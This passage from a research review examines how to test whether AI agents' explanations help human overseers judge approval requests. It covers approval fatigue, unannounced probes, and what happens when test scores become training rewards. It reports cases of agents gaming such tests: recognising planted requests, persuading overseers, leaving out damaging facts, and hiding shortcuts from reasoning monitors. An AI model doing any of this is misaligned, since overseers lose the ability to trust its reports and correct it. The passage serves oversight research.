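Most other evidence also suggests that people rely more on AI when they have less time. In a pathology experiment with 28 participants, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that the weight people gave to an AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats the effect as well enough established to validate a new measure of reliance. It compares programmers given one hour for a task with others given four, and expects a valid measure to give the first group higher scores.

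But a shortage of time can also reduce reliance. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to study a case before their first answer from the time they had for their final decision. The effect of study time depended on the task. With more time for the final decision, people were more likely to follow the AI, although they generally stuck to their first answers. Perhaps people in a hurry keep the answer they already have. In an approval prompt, that answer is usually the agent's proposal, so a test without a deadline will probably underestimate how many bad requests overseers approve.

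### Feedback after each answer

In many experiments, researchers tell participants the right answer after each item. Participants can then learn how common bad requests are, which clues matter and how far to trust the AI, even if they learn nothing from the explanations.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, found signs of this in research on predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, people without legal training predicted reoffending surprisingly well, but they received immediate feedback. Accuracy was considerably lower in studies without immediate feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the good performance was probably an artefact of the experiment's design. The studies may have differed in other ways, so giving feedback to a random half of the participants would be a cleaner test.

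Giving overseers feedback during a test raises their scores, but it can also make an explanation look less useful. Suppose most of the company's protected archives have "HR" in their names. Overseers who see only bare prompts will work this out after a few corrections and start to catch up with those who read explanations. The test will then understate how much the explanations would help someone answering a single request without feedback.

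When overseers get feedback at work, it is often one-sided. An overseer may hear from a regulator after approving an unlawful deletion, but nothing happens after they refuse a safe one, so an overly cautious overseer may never learn of the mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that courts have a similar problem, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. For most queries, the realistic test gives no feedback until the end.

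The review also points out that participants in these experiments see only consistent, relevant information, while judges have to pick it out of police reports, victim statements and much else. A test prompt without the usual clutter will similarly make overseers look more capable than they are.

### One explanation or twenty

Even without feedback, people improve with practice. Suppose two groups each answer 20 requests. Without explanations, accuracy rises steadily from 60% on the first request to 70% on the last. With explanations, it rises from 61% to 79%. Explanations therefore raise average accuracy from 65% to 70%, but they raise accuracy on the first request by only 1 point. The rest of the gain comes from people learning to read this agent's explanations. That skill is useful to someone who answers such requests every day, but not to someone who will only ever answer one.

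Averaging can also understate a benefit. Suppose accuracy on the first request is 60% without explanations and 75% with them, then rises steadily to 80% in both groups. The average gain is 7.5 points, half the 15-point gain on the first request.

To measure what one explanation transfers, the tester needs each person's score on the first request. People can practise on unrelated requests beforehand, so that they already know how the prompt works. The tester should be careful about excluding those who do badly in practice. In Swaroop and colleagues' two experiments, about a fifth of the recruits failed the practice puzzles and took no further part. A company can't assume that all its overseers would have passed.

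### How many people the test needs

One answer per person is very little information, so the test needs many people. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the accuracy rates in the two groups, the number needed in each is approximately:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, so if the explanation makes no difference, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size, at 80%.

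| Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | about 80 |
| 60% | 70% | about 350 |
| 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |

With 50 people in each group, a tester would have an 18% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%. If a study of that size finds no benefit, that is weak evidence that there is none.

Testers also need separate scores for good and bad requests, and each person can answer only one request. Detecting a 10-point difference of this kind in both scores takes four groups of about 350 people, or 1,400 in total. It is best to spread them over many requests, because a result from one archive may depend on something unique to that archive. If the explanation helps much more with some requests than others, the test needs even more people.

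Having 35 people answer ten requests each would give less information than 350 independent answers, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 350 answers are equivalent to only 350 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 125 independent ones. Practice would also affect the nine answers each person gives after the first.

### Approval fatigue

A test participant on a first attempt is fresh, but a working overseer may have already approved 60 requests that day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue* as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". In responses to a US government consultation in 2026, Anthropic and Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind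 expect some attackers to cause the fatigue deliberately, so a dangerous request may arrive after many harmless ones.

Many users respond by turning permission prompts off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A study of how people answer prompts will miss users who no longer receive them, who may be the most fatigued. But users who turn prompts off may still be paying attention to the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

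The best long-term data come from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Written comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

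Approval of the agents' code rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. This is evidence against the possibility that the code had improved and deserved more approval. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers who find nothing to change have less to write, and experience may have taught some of them which agents to trust. The study didn't directly measure code quality, so it can't show whether reviewers missed more defects.

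Explanations can worsen the fatigue they are meant to relieve. If each takes 30 seconds to read, 100 of them take up 50 minutes of an overseer's day. Salerno and colleagues suggest reserving stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. A short test of such a warning on new participants will probably overstate how well it works, because people pay less attention to warnings they have seen many times.

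Fatigue builds up over many prompts, but transfer has to be measured on a single prompt. To measure transfer under fatigue, a tester can have each person answer a long series of prompts without feedback and score only one near the end. The other prompts should look like the scored one but contain no facts that would help with it.

### Unannounced probes

Anthropic used a design like this in 2026 with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew someone was evaluating their work, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

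By comparison, Hossain and colleagues' participants refused 45% of unsafe requests with the plainest screen and 76% with the best one, even though those violations were subtler. They knew their job was to judge requests, and half the requests were unsafe. The people and tasks also differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests a test people know about can greatly overstate how much they catch at work.

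The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the fall, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. Only placing the dangerous command at random would rule this out. Anthropic's article also doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for harmless commands, so the fall could mean that they became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve everything.

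The same method could test explanations. If half the testers had seen an explanation alongside the dangerous command, a study of this size could have reliably detected a rise in the refusal rate from 13.6% to about 20%.

Probing a company's own overseers is more realistic because their work has real consequences, but each person provides only one clean result, since anyone who learns about the probe will watch for others. Waiting until the end of the study to tell them delays this, though they may warn each other sooner. If a company has 40 overseers and gives half of them the explanation, it could reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 60% only if accuracy reached about 94%. Smaller companies would have to pool their results or rely on outside participants.

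### Freezing the task

An unannounced probe shows what the overseer does, but not what they knew. Mica Endsley's *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique*, or SAGAT, measures what a pilot knows. The tester stops a flight simulator at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks the pilot about the situation, then compares the answers with the simulator's records. Some questions cover what the pilot has noticed, and others cover what it means or what will happen next.

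For the archive, a tester could freeze the screen while the overseer is reading the prompt and ask:

- Which folder does the agent want to delete?
- Does any law require the company to keep it?
- What else could the agent delete if you approved?

The interruption may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Endsley reports two studies in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* in which the questions did not disturb people's normal behaviour, but McGowan and Banbury (2004) found that such interruptions made people perform worse. Endsley's evidence also may not apply to approval prompts, because answering the questions could take longer than the whole decision. A question about the law could also prompt an overseer to think about it for the first time.

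As with teach-back, the tester can avoid much of this problem by asking the questions only after the overseer has approved or refused. But the overseer may then describe what they knew in a way that justifies the decision. The tester can have a separate group answer the questions before deciding, and leave that group's decisions out of the results.

Another objection is that blanking the screen tests memory, and pilots and overseers don't need to memorise what they can look up at a glance. Leaving the prompt visible solves this but lets people find facts they hadn't read, so it will overstate what they knew when they decided. Eye tracking avoids both the interruption and the memory problem. It can show that an overseer never looked at the line about payroll records, but not that someone who did look understood it.

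Despite these problems, freezing may work better than asking people afterwards how aware they were. In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared freezing with self-ratings and interviews during a military planning exercise. Only the answers given during freezes had a statistically significant correlation with task performance.

Correct answers don't guarantee the right action. In a flight simulator study by Midkiff and Hansman (1993), airline pilots about to land could overhear radio messages suggesting that another aircraft was still on the runway. Many checked with air traffic control or each other instead of immediately abandoning the landing, partly because they didn't trust information they had only overheard. Freezing the simulator to question them at that moment could have shown that they knew about the aircraft, but not that they would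 hesitate.

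## What happens when the tests are used to train the explainer

So far, the tests have measured explanations that the AI would have written anyway. A developer can also use a test's score as a reward, training the AI to write explanations that score highest. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone uses it as a target. Here, the score could stop tracking how much decision-relevant knowledge reaches the overseer.

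Just picking the highest-scoring explanation from a large batch has some of this effect. Suppose each score is the sum of the knowledge an explanation conveys and the effect of its tone, which conveys nothing. Suppose also that the two are unrelated and both follow bell curves. If they vary equally, tone accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over a typical explanation. If tone's standard deviation is three times that of knowledge, it accounts for 90%. Training can go further, because it can produce explanations unlike any the tester has seen.

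### How each score could rise without more knowledge

In a prediction test, an explanation can leak the answer the overseer is meant to predict. Testing people on new cases makes this harder, but the agent could still write rules that sound specific, such as "I would keep the archive if anyone had opened it in the last 18 months". An overseer with no other information will probably follow the rule, whether or not it is true. The agent could also change its behaviour to be easier to predict. An agent that proposes deleting every folder is perfectly predictable, so rewarding predictability favours simple policies over good ones.

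If an agent is rewarded for a low unsafe approval rate, it can earn the reward by warning overseers about every request. Also rewarding a high legitimate approval rate prevents this. But the agent might learn to recognise the requests that testers plant, perhaps by their odd file names, and warn overseers only about those. Both rates would look excellent in the test, but overseers would get no warning about real bad requests.

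An explainer can raise agreement with an informed reference decision by persuading overseers, particularly if the same overseers supply the reference by deciding again. Suppose 25% of judges who see only the files would approve a request. A persuasive explanation leads 90% of overseers to approve it. When they see the files and decide again, 80% still approve, and nobody who refused has switched. Their first and second answers therefore match 90% of the time. But a random overseer's first answer would match the answer of a random judge who saw only the files just 30% of the time.

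The share of value recovered depends on which outcomes the tester counts. Suppose for a tenth of the archives that pass the agent's check, deletion would also destroy backups, an extra loss of 100 each, and the payoff table doesn't include backups. An overseer who approves every archive that passes seems to earn 6.2 per request, which is 100% of the value of the agent's evidence, but loses 1.1. An agent that helped write the table could get a perfect score by leaving the backups out.

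The agent could also raise the share recovered by finding out less. Suppose it replaces its check with a cruder one that is worth only 2 per request but very easy to explain. The share might rise from 65% to 100% while the overseer's payoff fell from 4.05 to 2. Rewarding the payoff instead of the share removes this incentive.

Calibration can improve if every explanation makes overseers doubt themselves. If they are right 60% of the time but report 95% confidence, adding the same disclaimer to every explanation might bring their confidence down to 60%. They would then be perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score would improve from 0.36 to 0.24, even though they knew no more about the archives. The AUC would not improve, because the disclaimer doesn't make them more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

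An agent that decides when to ask the overseer can also defeat all these tests by asking about the easy cases and deciding the hard ones itself.

### Training a model's reasoning to make it predictable

Developers have little experience training models on most of these scores, but they have tried training on prediction scores. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In their main set-up, a question contains a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".

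1. The model answers the question with the cue and again without it.
2. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts what the model answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state outright that the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
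4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. The weight of each example depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

The reward does not favour either following or ignoring the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion but justified "no" by saying the offence was minor. After training, it reasoned that most people would say yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered no. The model was as sycophantic as before, but a reader could now tell that the answer reflected the user's opinion.

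Hase and Potts score the simulator with the *G-mean*:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A simulator that flags every answer gets a G-mean of 0 because it clears none. On one set of logic questions, training raised the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. If false alarms were exactly 3%, the G-mean would rise from 34% to 92%. The gains across four datasets were between 31 and 48 points, and the paper's headline figure is 35.

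The gains were much smaller when the second question was a general variation on the first, for example with "least" in place of "most". The main reported gain was 2 points of accuracy. On two of the four datasets, the reasoning became more useful to the simulator, adding 2.4 and 3 points to its accuracy instead of 1.5. On the other two, the simulator improved because the model's answers had changed, apparently becoming more consistent. This shows that a prediction score can rise without any improvement in the explanation, although the change in answers isn't harmful in itself.

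A planted cue may be easier because the model can pass the test by adding one sentence about an obvious possible influence. The training method also made a difference. When Hase and Potts left out the rewriting step and only rewarded the best of several attempts, the reasoning grew from 137 words to 187. With rewriting, it stayed at about 133 words, and the simulator did better on cues that were not used in training, with a G-mean of 81% compared with 67% without rewriting.

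### Explanations that help weak readers and mislead strong ones

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE to find the causes of surprising behaviour by editing prompts. They cite the gap between 35 points and 2 as evidence that planted hints can overstate general performance. They also trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, using reports from CHIVE's investigations as training examples. Each report listed the causes of a behaviour and the edits that had confirmed them.

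Five other models, from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted the effects of edits in new cases. The explanations the Qwen models wrote before training made no difference. The ones they wrote after training helped the weakest predictors and made the strongest ones worse. These later explanations contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour.

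The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learned to name a plausible cause for its verdicts without learning when that cause applied. Karvonen and colleagues asked it why it had sided with users who gave their opinion about a moral dispute. Before training, it almost never mentioned the opinion. After training, it cited the opinion as the reason in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict, and in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made no difference.

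The models learned by imitating reports and weren't rewarded for a predictor's score, so this isn't a pure case of Goodhart's law. But a developer using a weak predictor as the judge would have seen the score rise and rewarded the same misleading explanations. The tests may also have missed some of what the models learned. In cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models named it more often, although Karvonen and colleagues treat this as preliminary because the same system produced the training data and the test.

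### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

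Google penalized shortcuts, and the model exposed itself to the penalty by mentioning them. Hase and Potts reward a model for reporting a cue's influence and don't penalize it for following the cue, so it loses no reward by being honest. Adding a penalty for following cues would give the model a reason to hide their influence, as in Google's run.

Google's penalty also affected the written reasoning that the model uses to work out an answer, but an agent can write its explanation to the overseer separately from that reasoning. A developer can then train only the explanation and compare it with the untrained reasoning. Hase and Potts train the reasoning itself, so they lose this check.

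Even without training on the tests, a model's reasoning is an imperfect record of why it made a choice. When Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When they moved the show from first on the list to last, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses.

An agent that asks for permission may face an incentive like the one in Google's run, even if nobody scores its explanations. Suppose its developer rewards it for finishing tasks. If the agent mentions the auditor's letter, the overseer refuses, the archive stays and the agent gets no reward. Training will therefore favour explanations that leave the letter out.

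### Training on human approval

Many developers have trained models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this training made a model better at convincing people its answers were right but no better at the tasks. Participants had three to ten minutes to check either the model's answers to questions about long passages or programs it had written. After the training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

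The result is now doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and its reward easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They also explain that the reward in the programming task came from the two easiest tests for each problem, so it did not depend on human approval. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

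An appendix to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less when the reward depended only on whether an answwas truly correct. But on the passage questions, the explanations were unconvincing and people often said they were unsure, because the model was not rewarded for explaining well. The bugs may have affected these results too. Even so, the problem remains for deference queries, since an agent rewarded for being right about archives has no incentive to help the overseer see why it is right.

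### The case for training anyway

Even if a developer never trains on these scores, the model's other training will shape its explanations. A reward for being predictable may be safer than a reward for approval or for finishing tasks. Asking for better explanations seems to achieve less than training for them. Hase and Potts told Qwen3-235B exactly how the simulation test worked, which helped, but the best prompt still left it 25 points behind the trained version.

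Some of the gains carry over to new situations. On cues that had not appeared in training, the same model's G-mean rose from 35% to 70%. A smaller model from the same family, with 4 billion parameters, started at the same level and reached 61%, so larger models may benefit more. Training another model on general-knowledge questions raised its score by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. Accuracy on the questions themselves usually fell by 1 or 2 points.

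After training, cues that argued against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking it as incorrect, were still hard to detect, and the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. Training with planted cues did not help with general variations, nor did training with general variations help with planted cues.

Karvonen and colleagues found broader gains when they trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would have changed their behaviour. The training examples came from CHIVE's experiments on ordinary conversations. The researchers then tested the models on moral disputes, asking whether removing the user's opinion would have changed the model's verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where that was correct and 9% of those where it was wrong. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved less on this test, going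 from never answering yes to doing so in 11% of the cases where it was correct, with no false alarms.

An overseer could ask such a model whether the agent would still have proposed the deletion if the law had protected the archive, which is a yes/no question of the same kind. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same transcripts. When the researchers trained one model on another's behaviour, it predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did after the same training. A company could therefore ask a separate model, which gains nothing from getting the deletion approved.

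Training a model to describe itself can also change how it behaves, so that its descriptions apply to an earlier version. Karvonen and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the original model's responses to ordinary prompts. With the penalty, the trained model's behaviour barely changed, but its predictions got no better. The same penalty should make it harder for an agent to raise a prediction score by adopting a simpler policy.

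### Checks that stay out of the reward

A developer can train the explainer on one test and use another only as a check. Suppose training raises the accuracy of overseers' predictions from 60% to 80%, but the overseers approve as many bad requests as before. The training has then improved their predictions while adding little of the knowledge their decisions need.

The two tests should be vulnerable to different tricks. Blanket warnings lower the unsafe approval rate and can also correct overconfidence, so calibration is a poor check on a reward for catching bad requests. Payoff is a better check because an overseer who refuses everything earns 0.

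A check becomes less reliable each time the developer uses it to choose between versions of the model. If 20 versions are equally good and each result has a standard error of 3 points, the highest-scoring version will score about 5.6 points above average by chance. The developer should save the check for the final decision and write new requests for the next model.

Informed judges who have never read the agent's explanation would reveal the problem in the example where agreement was 90%. Replacing these judges regularly helps, because an agent that trains against the same three people for months could learn their quirks, such as a tendency to refuse anything that mentions payroll. CHIVE's results suggest also using readers of different abilities, since an explanation that helps only the weakest readers may be wrong.

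Another safeguard is a critic that looks for mistakes before the judge decides what to reward. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its solutions, while a weaker model judged whether they were correct. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A single critique gave most of the benefit.

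In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to trust its objections instead of checking them. The experiments measured the accuracy of the judge's verdicts and did not train a model on them.

### Whether honesty earns more than deception

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the incentive directly. Their benchmark has an AI argue for the true answer to a question in one run and for the false answer in another. After each run, the judge states a probability for the answer that the AI defended. The *agent score difference* is the advantage of being honest:

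agent score difference = ln(probability of the true answer after the AI defends it) − ln(probability of the false answer after the AI defends it)

The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Suppose the law protects the archive. An overseer who hears an honest explanation sees an 80% chance that it does, and one who hears a false explanation sees a 60% chance that it doesn't. The difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29, so the honest explanation scores higher. If the false explanation had raised the second figure to 90%, the difference would be −0.12 and training would favour the false explanation.

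The judge's accuracy can be misleading here. A judge who believes whatever the AI says would be highly accurate on school mathematics problems, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time. But the agent score difference would be 0, because the AI would have scored just as well by defending a wrong answer.

A small experiment with 100 such problems used GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model, as the judge. Debates between two AIs gave honesty the largest advantage. A single AI arguing for one answer, the setup closest to an approval prompt, did no better than letting the judge decide without hearing any argument. When the judge could also question that AI, honesty's advantage was even smaller, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. An overseer who responds to a request by asking the agent for more information therefore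 has a reason to check the answers against the files.

The measure needs questions with known answers, and it assumes that a model told to deceive will do so about as well as one that learned to deceive through training. A more capable model might find lies that did not come up in the test. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore also check how the advantage changes as the AI becomes more persuasive. The advantage grew in debates, but there was no clear trend when a judge questioned a single AI.

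The average agent score difference can also be positive when lying would raise the agent's score on some requests. Suppose an overseer ignores the agent and always puts the chance of legal protection at 20%. The agent score difference is +1.39 for each unprotected archive and −1.39 for each protected one. If 20% of archives are protected, the average is +0.83, so an agent that always tells the truth scores higher than one that always lies. But an agent can score higher still by telling the truth about the unprotected archives and lying about the protected ones, so a tester should report the score difference for each group separately.
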